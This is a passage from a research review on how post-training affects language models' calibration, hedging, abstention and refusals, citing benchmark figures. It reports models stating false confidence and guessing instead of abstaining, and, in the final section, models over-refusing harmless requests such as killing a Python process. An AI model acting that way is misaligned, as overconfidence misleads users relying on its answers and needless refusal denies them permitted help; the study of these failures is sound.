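Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of Llama 2 70B's probabilities. They then asked several RLHF models to state their confidence. On a set of trivia questions, ChatGPT's calibration error was 0.140 when they estimated confidence from ten repeated answers and 0.068 when the model stated a percentage. A measure of how well confidence picked out the correct answers barely changed, from 0.869 to 0.879. For Llama 2 70B Chat, stating a percentage cut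 the calibration error from 0.151 to 0.071, but the other measure fell from 0.865 to 0.793. This suggests that calibration can improve while confidence becomes worse at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, although the second measure also depends on accuracy.

Repeated answers are also an imprecise measure of confidence when a model is very confident. If it gives its most common answer 95% of the time on one question and 99% on another, ten samples per question will often all agree in both cases, and its confidence will appear to be 100% on both.

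The clearest sign of distortion in this work is in the phrases GPT-4 used to express confidence. On science questions, its calibration error was 0.148 when Tian and colleagues read phrases such as "likely" as the probabilities people usually attach to them. The error fell to 0.028 when they instead assigned each phrase the accuracy GPT-4 had shown when using it on other questions. GPT-4's choice of phrase was therefore informative about its accuracy, even though the usual meanings of the phrases did not match how often it was right.

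Fitting a single temperature isn't always enough to correct calibration. When Tian and colleagues fitted one to ChatGPT's repeated answers, the error on the science questions fell from 0.256 to 0.180. Because the effect of RLHF on calibration varies, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, trained a method that chooses a different temperature for each token. It improved calibration by 10% to 50% compared with earlier methods.

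### Comparing base and finished models

Recent work mostly compares base models with their post-trained versions, so it measures the effect of all post-training. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six such pairs on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. They ran the post-trained models with and without the chat template, which separates the effect of training from that of the conversation format. Average expected calibration error rose from 0.06 in the base models to 0.19 in the post-trained models without the template and 0.22 with it, so training accounted for most of the increase.

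When models rated a particular answer, their confidence was on average 16 to 27 percentage points higher if the answer appeared in the assistant's turn rather than the user's. Who gave an answer has no bearing on whether it is correct, so the models were responding to the wrong part of the input. Moving the answer to the user's turn reduced overconfidence without retraining.

Calibration doesn't get worse on every task. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared eight pairs of base and finished models on sorting user requests into categories. Five of the finished models were less well calibrated than their base models, and three were better calibrated. For Qwen2.5-7B, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.173 in the base model to 0.066 in the finished one. On MMLU, however, *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe,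 2026) reports that ECE for the same pair rose from 0.044 to 0.213.

Proskurina and colleagues compared three pairs of models on several benchmarks. One of their measures is the entropy of the probabilities over the answer options, scaled from 0 (complete certainty) to 1 (every option equally likely). They don't report discrimination, but their averages allow a rough version of the slope test. Every model scored higher on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, than on MMLU, so a model whose certainty is a useful signal of its accuracy should be less certain on MMLU.

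| Model | Entropy, ARC-Easy | Entropy, MMLU | Difference in entropy | Difference in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 0.235 | 0.430 | 0.195 | 8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, finished | 0.127 | 0.131 | 0.004 | 9.9 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 0.215 | 0.680 | 0.465 | 20.5 |
| Mistral-7B, finished | 0.117 | 0.328 | 0.211 | 23.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 0.188 | 0.608 | 0.420 | 18.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, finished | 0.173 | 0.457 | 0.284 | 13.8 |

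The finished Qwen model is almost equally certain on both benchmarks, although it is about ten points less accurate on MMLU. In Mistral, the difference in entropy between the benchmarks halved while the difference in accuracy grew. Both results look like flattening. Llama's result is less clear because its entropy difference shrank by about a third and its accuracy difference by about a quarter. Two benchmarks provide only weak evidence about a slope, and a model could still separate correct answers from wrong ones within each benchmark.

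The results are different for stated confidence. The Llama base model's stated confidence averaged 49% on ARC-Easy, 48% on MMLU and 47% on a test of common sense. In the finished model, the averages were 90%, 92% and 91%. Accuracy differed by more than ten points between the easiest and hardest benchmarks in both versions, but average stated confidence did not track accuracy in either. Post-training raised the average by about 43 points on each benchmark, but the base model's averages already barely differed between benchmarks.

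This shift improved calibration on ARC-Easy, where the finished model was right 82% of the time, and the expected calibration error (ECE) of its stated confidence fell from 0.330 to 0.085. On MMLU, where the model was right 68% of the time, the same level of confidence was too high, and ECE rose from 0.166 to 0.237.

Proskurina and colleagues also had the models explain each answer they chose five times. After post-training, the explanations became more alike in every comparison, but the variety of word pairs within them sometimes rose. Neither change was consistently associated with a change in calibration, so narrower wording does not reliably show whether a model's confidence still matches its accuracy.

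### Does the ranking survive preference training?

Slocum and colleagues come closest to isolating the preference stage. They took a Mistral model that had been through SFT and trained it with DPO on a broad preference dataset. The DPO model was significantly worse calibrated than the SFT model on both MMLU and TruthfulQA. However, they measured calibration error and squared error, not discrimination.

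In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) measured whether a model loses track of when it is likely to be wrong. They trained a finished Qwen3-4B model in three ways on the same material and tested it on seven tasks. They measured its confidence as either the probability of the option it chose or the probability of "Yes" when they asked it whether its answer was correct. GRPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm.

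| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

After DPO, calibration error fell, but the model's confidence became slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, as measured by AUROC. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower calibration error to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between an overconfident model's accuracy and its confidence without any change in confidence. The fall in AUROC comes almost entirely from the GSM8K mathematics problems, where it dropped from 0.773 to 0.629. The model got only about 6% of those problems wrong, so that AUROC is based on few errors. The average AUROC on the other six tasks didn't change.

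So DPO did not cause a general loss of discrimination in this experiment. But the experiment did not test ordinary preference fine-tuning, because the training data came from the same benchmark tasks and from questions about whether the model's own answers were right. The starting model had also already been through reinforcement learning, which could have reduced its discrimination before the experiment began.

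A model with a good AUROC can still have another problem, because AUROC doesn't measure how far apart the confidences are. Xie and colleagues used confidence to decide when the model should look up information before answering a trivia question. The original model could separate sure answers from unsure ones, but most of its confidences were close to 0 or 1, so raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 only increased the share of questions that triggered a search from 25% to 31%. After SFT, the same change increased the share from 1.6% to 83.5%.

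Training on verifiable rewards can affect a model's confidence differently at different points in an answer. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a finished Qwen2.5-7B model on mathematics without preference data. They tested whether the concentration of the model's next-token probabilities before it began to reason predicted which problems it would solve. The AUROC for this prediction fell from 0.594 in the starting model to 0.320 after reinforcement learning.

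An AUROC of 0.320 is worse than chance, but the ranking is still informative. Reversing it would give 0.680, which is better than the starting model's score. The measure also uses only the first token of the reply, so the result may just reflect a change in how the model opens its answers after training.

The model's confidence over its whole reasoning became more useful. When Li and colleagues took a majority vote among only the most confident tenth of the model's answers, accuracy was 62.8%, compared with 57.4% for a vote among all of them. The same filter made almost no difference in the starting model. After SFT on another model's reasoning, the filter lowered accuracy from 59.8% to 54.4%.

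### Signals that stay inside the model

If a probe of a model's internal activations can predict errors that its stated confidence misses, the model has information about those errors that it doesn't express. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found that the stated probabilities of a model that forecasts events discriminated as well as a probe did (AUROCs of 0.758 and 0.756) but were less well calibrated. Forecasts stated at 93% were right only 70% of the time, and the probe's expected calibration error was half that of the stated probabilities. But on questions from one unfamiliar news source, the AUROC of the stated probabilities fell to 0.587, close to chance.

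In other models, stated confidence also ranks answers less well than probes do. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports that in two reasoning models, probes were better calibrated than stated confidence and better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. A probe trained only on trivia could still rank answers to mathematics problems, but its probabilities no longer matched the model's accuracy. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a probe detected corrupted steps in the reasoning, while stated confidence mostly reflected whether the final answer looked plausible.

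None of this shows that post-training caused the gap. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) found that the stated confidence of a base model, Qwen2.5-7B, was already largely disconnected from its internal signal of accuracy. They asked the model each question 50 times to measure its accuracy on it, then trained one probe on the model's internal activity to predict that accuracy and another to predict the confidence it stated. Both probes worked, but they relied on almost unrelated directions in that activity (the cosine similarity was below 0.04, where 1 would mean the same direction).

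Miao and Ungar also took a direction associated with stated confidence in the base models and added it to the internal activity of the post-trained models. This moved the post-trained Qwen model's average stated confidence to values from 39% to 99%, compared with 88% without the change. The experiment shows that the mechanism for stating confidence survived post-training. Miao and Ungar suggest that post-trained models are overconfident because they fail to read out an accuracy signal that is still there, but the experiment doesn't show that this signal survived. Showing that would require training the same accuracy probe on the base and post-trained versions and comparing its AUROC.

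A probe's success doesn't mean that the model uses the information it finds. The probe learns from thousands of answers marked right or wrong, and it may find a pattern that plays no part in how the model writes its reply.

### Acting on low confidence

A model can also have information about its weaknesses and fail to act on it. In *MIRROR*, Wang (2026) tested this in 16 finished models using tasks that required skills from different subjects. A model could answer by itself, use a tool or pass the task on. Wang counted how often it answered by itself and was wrong in subjects where it was weak.

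This failure rate was 60.0% when the models had no information about their own abilities and 60.5% when Wang gave them their scores by subject. Adding an instruction about how to use the scores reduced it to 51.4%. It fell to 14.3% when an outside program used the scores to take away each model's weak subjects.

The second figure is the most informative because the scores should have changed what the models did, but on average they made no difference, so the problem was not just missing information. The large drop at the end is less surprising, because a task the model no longer handles can't count as its failure. The model would not have failed about 39% of the tasks the program took away.

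Wang also reports that every model was overconfident, citing a positive "MIRROR gap". This gap is the absolute difference between a model's accuracy when it bets on its answer and its accuracy when it answers normally, so it can't be negative and doesn't measure confidence. Better evidence of overconfidence comes from tasks that combined two subjects, where average confidence was above 73% for every model and accuracy was below 54%.

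All 16 models had already been post-trained, so MIRROR can't show whether their base models would have made better use of the same scores.

### Why rewarding correct guesses can have the same effect

Overconfidence doesn't require preference data. Consider a group of questions that a model can't tell apart, where A is the right answer to a share p of them and B to the rest. Let π be the probability that the model answers A. Pretraining rewards the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, which averages

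p · log π + (1 − p) · log(1 − π)

This is highest when π equals p, so the best model is also calibrated. If training instead gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is

p · π + (1 − p) · (1 − π)

This is linear in π, so whenever p is above one half, the best choice is to answer A every time, whether p is 0.6 or 0.99. All such questions get the same output probabilities, even though some answers are much more likely to be wrong than others.

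A KL penalty preserves some of the difference between less and more certain answers. If the reference model is calibrated and β is 0.1, the optimum formula turns a probability of 0.6 into 0.92 and one of 0.9 into 0.99996. The ranking stays the same and the odds move further apart, but both answers look nearly certain. With β at 0.01, both probabilities would be too close to 1 to tell apart with any practical number of samples.

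In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) develop the first half of this argument for whole answers. Suppose a base model gives its most common answer 70% of the time on questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time. It could reduce its prediction error by giving that answer less often, and they argue that pretraining makes improvements that are this easy to learn. But the model can make this adjustment only if it can estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give that answer.

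The theory predicts that base models will be calibrated when they answer in a word or a sentence, but not necessarily when they reason first, because the answer then depends on reasoning they haven't yet written. Nakkiran and colleagues confirmed this on four datasets with models of up to 70 billion parameters. Finished models were not reliably calibrated in any format. Since reasoning alone can make a base model less calibrated, comparing a base model that answers directly with a finished model that reasons would overstate how much training harms calibration.

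Kalai and colleagues (2025), cited by Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, argue that benchmarks also encourage guessing, because most give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, which makes guessing always the better strategy. Preference tuning can then make overconfidence worse. Leng and colleagues (2025), cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, show that the reward models used in RLHF often favour confident answers whether or not they are correct.

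### Training that restores confidence

One remedy is to reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. If it states confidence c, and y is 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, training can penalize the squared error (c − y)². The average of this penalty over many answers is the Brier score. For answers that are right with probability p, the average penalty is lowest when c equals p.

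However, a model can get much of this reward without distinguishing which of its answers are more likely to be right. Suppose it answers equal numbers of hard and easy questions, and is right on 50% of the hard ones and 90% of the easy ones. If it always states 99% confidence, its average penalty is 0.294. If it always states 70%, its overall accuracy, the penalty falls to 0.21. If it states 50% on hard questions and 90% on easy ones, the penalty falls to 0.17, so about two thirds of the total improvement comes from lowering confidence equally on every question.

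This may help explain a result in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026). Standard reinforcement learning for stated confidence improved the Brier score and ECE but worsened AUROC. The models tried only a few confidence values on each question, so training had little variety to select from. A preliminary round of SFT doubled the number of values they tried, and all three measures then improved. *CALIBER* (2026), which trains models to state confidence both before and after reasoning, also found that methods that improve one of ECE and AUROC can worsen the other.

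SFT can improve both, as it did for the Qwen3-4B model. The training used correct answers the model had written itself, because training on the original GSM8K solutions had lowered its accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1-mini stated a wider range of confidence levels after fine-tuning on exam questions, mathematics and trivia. Its calibration and discrimination also improved on medical and legal questions, which were not part of the training.

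SFT may have taught the models something new about their own errors, so these results don't prove that the earlier signal had survived. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) comes closer to recovering what post-training changed, because it uses the base model to adjust the post-trained model's confidence. It does this with unlabeled questions, whereas ordinary temperature scaling needs labeled answers to find the right temperature.

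## Do models hedge the same way whether or not they know the answer?

Users usually have to judge a model's confidence from its wording. A hedge, such as "I think" or "perhaps", weakens a claim, and an expression of certainty, such as "I'm sure", strengthens it. A plain statement contains neither. A model can also abstain, or say it doesn't know instead of answering.

Whether a model answers plainly, hedges or abstains should depend on how likely it is to be wrong. It should name the capital of France plainly, but hedge or abstain on an obscure drug dose that it may well get wrong. Instead, a model may add the same caveats to every answer, so that even "Paris" comes with advice to check a reliable source, or it may sound equally sure of everything, including the dose. In either case, its hedging doesn't vary with the chance of error, so readers can't tell from the wording which answers to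 check.

### Sure and wrong

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models available in 2023, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and three sizes of Llama 2. The researchers asked 284 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, using 49 different instructions. One was the ordinary exam format, and the rest asked the model to reason step by step, say how certain it was, or both. The researchers then searched the answers for 76 expressions of certainty and 105 hedges.

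With the ordinary instruction, only 5% of answers contained any phrase about confidence. Asking for such a phrase raised this to 65%. Averaged over all instructions but the ordinary one, 20% of answers contained an expression of certainty and 14% a hedge. Six of the nine models used significantly more expressions of certainty than hedges, but the smallest Llama 2 model and Claude Instant used more hedges than expressions of certainty.

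Answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time and hedged answers 32%, where random guessing would score 25%. The wording was therefore somewhat informative, but a wrong answer was about as likely to sound sure as to be hedged. These rates imply about nine wrong answers of each kind in a typical set of 100 answers.

Zhou and colleagues also studied how people respond to this wording. They showed 25 participants questions about little-known capitals, along with only the opening words of an AI's answer, and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. Participants looked up hedged answers about 90% of the time. They relied on both plain statements and answers with expressions of certainty nearly 90% of the time, so a model that never comments on its confidence comes across as confident about everything.

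In an interactive version of the experiment, new participants saw full answers and learned after each of 50 questions whether they had been right to rely on the AI. When hedges appeared only on wrong answers and expressions of certainty only on right ones, people made the correct choice 97% of the time. Other groups saw five answers with misleading wording among the first twenty questions. When those five were correct but hedged, people recovered completely and chose correctly on 98% of the remaining questions. When the five were wrong but sounded sure, people chose correctly on only 86%, even though the wording of the later answers was always reliable. False assurance seems to do more lasting damage than needless caution, though a model that hedges everything would produce far more than five needless hedges.

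### Do raters dislike hedges?

Zhou and colleagues traced the overconfidence to RLHF. Hedges outnumbered expressions of certainty in the models without RLHF (davinci, the Llama 2 base models and text-davinci-002), while expressions of certainty were more common in the models with it (text-davinci-003 and Llama 2 Chat). The comparison between the two text-davinci models comes closest to isolating preference fine-tuning, although OpenAI may have changed other things between them. These counts show a shift in how often models use each kind of phrase, but testing for flattening would require counting hedges separately on right and wrong answers, before and after RLHF.

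To see what might cause the shift, the researchers scored replies to questions about capitals with an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. Plain statements averaged 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. Because all the questions were about capitals, this doesn't show whether the reward model would penalize hedges less on questions where they are appropriate.

The human preferences were much weaker. In the data sets used to train that reward model, hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than those with expressions of certainty. So raters favoured plain statements, which readers take as confident anyway, but not expressions of certainty.

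People and models tend to hedge when they know less, so hedged answers are probably worse on average. A rater who looked only at accuracy would also reject them more often, so raters' preference against them may be only partly bias.

### How a small penalty removes the hedges that matter

Even if raters only mildly dislike hedges, the amplification described earlier can remove most of them. If 55% of raters prefer the unhedged version of an otherwise identical answer, whatever the question, and β is 0.1, the optimum formula divides the odds of hedging by (0.55 / 0.45)¹⁰, or about 7.4.

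Suppose the reference model hedges on 80% of the questions it is likely to get wrong and on 5% of those it knows. After training, it hedges on 35% of the first group and 0.7% of the second. With a weaker penalty (β = 0.05), the figures are 7% and 0.1%. At each setting, training reduces the odds of hedging by the same factor in both groups. But nearly all the hedges that disappear come from questions the model is likely to get wrong, because most of the hedges were there to begin with. The difference in hedging between the groups falls from 75 percentage points to 34, or to 7 with the weaker penalty.

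A good rater should prefer a hedge when the answer is wrong, which would counteract this. But that works only if the rater notices the error. Let p be the chance that the answer is right and d the share of wrong answers that raters recognize as wrong. Suppose a hedge costs the model a reward of a when the answer looks right and earns it b when the rater sees that it is wrong. The average gain from hedging is

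(1 − p) · d · b − [1 − (1 − p) · d] · a

which is positive only when

(1 − p) · d > a / (a + b)

If b is three times a, the right-hand side is 0.25. When raters catch every error, hedging is the better strategy whenever the model is less than 75% likely to be right. When they catch half, it is better only below 50%, and when they catch a quarter or fewer, it is never better. Raters probably miss most errors on obscure questions, where models are also likely to be wrong and users can't easily tell. Even a mild dislike of uncertainty among raters can be enough to eliminate hedges on these questions.

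### Do different phrases mean different things?

If a model said "perhaps" whenever it was 90% confident, people would misread the word, but it could still inform anyone who learned how that model uses it. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested whether models at least use such phrases consistently.

They estimated a model's internal confidence in a sentence by drawing further answers to the same question and having another model check which of them contradicted the sentence. If 2 of 10 further answers contradict it, the confidence is 0.8. The measure for a phrase, which they call marker internal confidence, is the average over all the sentences in a data set where the model used that phrase:

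MIC(phrase) = (1 / S) · Σ conf(sentence)

where S is the number of such sentences. Using no phrase counts as a phrase of its own. The study covered 13 models and 11 data sets, and the prompt told the models to use such phrases when they were uncertain.

The table shows five of the models. The first two columns give the average error from using a phrase's MIC to predict the model's confidence in new sentences, either from the same data set or from a different one. The spread is the standard deviation of the phrases' MICs within a data set, divided by their mean. Rank agreement is the correlation between the phrases' order in one data set and their order in another.

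| Model | Error, same data set | Error, different data set | Spread between phrases | Rank agreement | Rank agreement without plain statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.27 |

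A phrase's meaning was fairly stable within a data set but less so across data sets, so the earlier finding that GPT-4's phrases became informative after reinterpretation may not hold for a new kind of question.

The models' average internal confidence also differed little from phrase to phrase, although their confidence in individual sentences generally ranged from 0 to 1 within a task. The averages tended to be even closer together in larger models, with a spread of only 0.08 in Gemini 3.1 Pro. That model also had some of the lowest prediction errors, at 0.08 and 0.12, but low errors are easy to achieve if nearly every phrase corresponds to about the same confidence.

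The high rank agreement in most models came largely from the distinction between plain statements and hedges. Leaving out plain statements lowered the agreement from 0.88 to 0.27 in Qwen3 32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 in Gemini 2.5 Flash, so which hedge these models chose had little consistent meaning across tasks. Only the smallest model in the table kept its full ranking.

The flattening is partial, since hedging still depends somewhat on confidence. It is unknown whether preference fine-tuning caused it, because Liu and Cohan tested models trained with RLHF and left the comparison with SFT for later work. Fine-tuning could also affect the measure of internal confidence. If it makes repeated answers more alike, they contradict one another less often, and the model's internal confidence appears higher whether or not it knows more.

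### Training a model to judge its own confidence

Reinforcement learning can also make expressed confidence more sensitive to the question if the reward is designed to encourage this. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained models to state a confidence score after every sentence. The score was meant to be faithful, which means it should match the model's internal confidence, again estimated from how well repeated answers agree.

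For each question, the model writes a group of answers. An answer's faithfulness, F, is the share of its sentences in which stated and internal confidence differ by less than a set tolerance. The researchers then ask the model to predict F for that answer and compute

Z = 1 − (F_predicted − F_actual)²

Z is 1 when the model judges its own performance perfectly. Ordinary reinforcement learning of this kind reinforces each answer according to its advantage, which is how far its reward exceeds the group's average. The new method splits that reward into faithfulness and everything else, including correctness and format. It multiplies the faithfulness part of an answer's advantage by 1 + Z only when the answer's faithfulness is above average.

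For example, if three of an answer's four sentences have faithful scores, F is 0.75. A model that predicts 0.75 gets a multiplier of 2, and one that predicts 0.25 gets 1.75. So most of the extra weight goes to any answer with above-average faithfulness, and predicting F accurately adds a smaller bonus.

The researchers used SFT to teach the models the format, then trained them on 2,000 trivia questions from the PopQA data set. They tested the models on ten data sets with a score called cMFG*, which runs from 0 to 1 (a perfect match between expressed and internal confidence). It refines an earlier score that was sensitive to how a model's internal confidence was distributed. The table gives averages over the ten data sets.

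| Model and method | Faithfulness (cMFG*) | Accuracy | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, original | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| With special prompting | 0.67 | 28% | 0.36 |
| With SFT on hedged answers | 0.66 | 31% | 0.29 |
| With ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
| With metacognitive feedback | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 8B, original | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
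| With special prompting | 0.63 | 51% | 0.29 |
| With SFT on hedged answers | 0.67 | 38% | 0.41 |
| With ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| With metacognitive feedback | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning with the same rewards but no self-judgement step worked fairly well on Llama, but Qwen scored 0.75 on PopQA and as low as 0.20 on another data set. With metacognitive feedback, Qwen scored at least 0.82 on all ten data sets.

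A plot of expressed confidence against internal confidence on PopQA is the most relevant result for flattening. The original models matched the two worst when internal confidence was low, while the trained models matched them about equally well at every level. This pattern suggests that the trained models' expressed confidence follows their internal confidence more closely, whereas higher average scores alone could have come from a uniform shift in expressed confidence.

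A faithful model can still be wrong. For example, a model that names the same wrong capital every time is perfectly faithful if it states full confidence. The Brier score in the table compares internal confidence with correctness, and for Llama it was better after ordinary reinforcement learning (0.20) than after metacognitive feedback (0.26).

The trained models output numbers, and a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rewrites their answers with suitable hedges. Faithfulness after rewriting was 0.82 for Llama and 0.83 for Qwen, so the rewriting lost little. Liu and colleagues separated the two steps partly because reinforcement learning tends toward mode collapse, and the faithfulness score doesn't penalize repeating the same hedge. Such repetition would be tedious, but it wouldn't be flattening as long as the model used its one hedge only when its confidence was low.

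### Guessing or admitting ignorance

Abstention is the clearest case, because the model has to decide whether to answer at all. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, measures this with *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is

incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

This is the share of questions the model answered wrongly, out of those it didn't answer correctly. It shows how often a model guesses when it doesn't know. The formula has no separate category for hedged answers, so it measures only abstention.

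Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) put the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both run at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis lists far lower rates for two Google models run at high effort, with 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

A low rate doesn't by itself show that a model distinguishes questions it can answer from those it can't, because a model that declined every question would score 0%. In an earlier set of results from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. The rate has to be read together with how much the model gets right.

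The benchmark's net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48. Claude Opus 5.5 got 66% of the questions right at a slightly lower effort setting. Together with Gemini 4 Carbon's guessing rate, these figures imply roughly the following results.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Partial or not attempted | Share correct when fully right or wrong |
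|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66% | 18% | 16% | 79% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 93% |

Claude Opus 5.5 answered more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, but it also gave more than three times as many wrong answers. By this estimate, it guessed on roughly half of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. When Gemini 4 Carbon gave an answer, it was much more likely to be right. But it may have declined some questions that it would have answered correctly, so a fair test of discrimination would need to make it answer every question.

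Rates among post-trained models range from 4% to 59%, which suggests that post-training has no single fixed effect on guessing. The change in Google's models within about a year suggests the same. On the original version of the benchmark, which included easier questions, *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro* reports a rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro and 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of that model's higher overall score to fewer hallucinations.

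But none of these figures has a matching figure for the base model. GPT-6.2 Astra and the Gemini models might each guess either more or less often than their base models would. The companies also differ in pretraining data, model designs and post-training methods, so the spread can't show how much preference fine-tuning contributed. The comparison would be hard to make even with access to the base models, because a base model may answer a factual question only because answers usually follow such questions in its training text.

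## Do refusals respond to the request or to its surface features?

"How do I kill a Python process?" is a routine question from a programmer whose program has frozen. A model should refuse to answer "How do I kill a person?", but a model that refuses both questions is reacting to the word "kill" rather than to the danger.

A model can also vary how it refuses, by declining in one stock sentence, explaining its reasons, or helping with the harmless part of the request. It may correctly decide which requests to refuse every time and still give the same reply to a naive question about medicines as to a plan for poisoning someone.

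A simple measure of sensitivity in the decision to refuse is the share of harmful requests a model refuses minus the share of harmless ones it refuses. A shift raises both shares, while flattening shrinks the difference between them. A model that refuses either everything or nothing scores zero.

### Questions that differ by a few words

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, and 200 harmful questions made by slightly editing them. The harmless questions cover figures of speech ("killing time"), violence in video games, definitions of alarming words and private details of fictional characters. The researchers read every reply themselves. The table counts only full refusals.

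| Model | Harmless questions refused | Harmful questions refused | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Chat, original system prompt | 38% | 99.5% | 61.5 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat, no system prompt | 14% | 97.5% | 83.5 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, no system prompt | 0.8% | 23.5% | 22.7 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, safety prompt | 9.6% | 87.5% | 77.9 |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 97.5% | 91.1 |

Llama 2's system prompt raised its refusal rate by 24 percentage points on harmless questions but by only 2 on harmful ones, where the rate was already near 100%. Mistral answered most of the harmful questions before a similar prompt was added, so the prompt mainly increased its refusals of those. Pushing a model toward refusal can therefore widen or narrow the gap between its refusal rates on harmful and harmless questions, depending on what those rates were to begin with.

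Röttger and colleagues attribute the unnecessary refusals to "lexical overfitting", in which safety training ties refusal to particular words. "Killing" may rarely have had a harmless meaning in Llama 2's safety data, but they couldn't check because Meta had not published that data.

Some replies suggest that the models were more sensitive to meaning than this explanation implies. When asked how to kill someone in the game *Call of Duty*, Llama 2 declined to explain how to hurt anyone "whether in a video game or in real life". When asked about killing time at an airport, it refused to promote harmful activities and then suggested ways to pass the time. Both replies reflected the harmless meaning of the request, but the word "kill" still affected them.

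### What changed between model generations

Newer models soon answered nearly all of XSTest's harmless questions, so Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automated the writing of harder ones for *OR-Bench*. A model with few safety restrictions wrote harmful prompts and rewrote each into several harmless ones that might still trigger a refusal. Three other models then voted on which rewrites were harmless. *OR-Bench* contains 80,000 harmless prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000, and 600 harmful prompts for comparison.

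| Developer | Older model | Hard harmless prompts refused | Newer model | Hard harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo (March 2023) | 57.4% | GPT-4o | 6.7% |
| Anthropic | Claude 2.1 | 99.8% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.8% |
| Meta | Llama 2 70B | 96.0% | Llama 3.1 70B | 3.0% |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Pro | 9.7% | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88.0% |

These rates look worse than they would in ordinary use because the hard subset contains only prompts that several leading models had refused. On the full set, Claude 2.1 refused 73% of prompts.

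A model may refuse fewer harmless prompts because it refuses less overall. The last version of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused only 12.7% of the hard harmless prompts, but it also refused only 62% of the harmful ones. Gemini moved in the opposite direction, refusing more of both. Across 32 models, the rank correlation between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones was 0.89, so models differed mostly in how readily they refuse. The GPT-4 models were an exception, as they rarely refused harmless prompts and were much safer than the last GPT-3.5 Turbo.

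*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it answered harmful ones unsafely. On OR-Bench prompts, Qwen2.5 7B refused 0.8% of the harmless ones and answered 0.16% of the harmful ones unsafely. Airavata, a Hindi model, refused 40.7% of the harmless ones but still answered 11.7% of the harmful ones unsafely. The lack of correlation doesn't contradict the earlier result, because a model can respond safely to a harmful prompt without refusing it.

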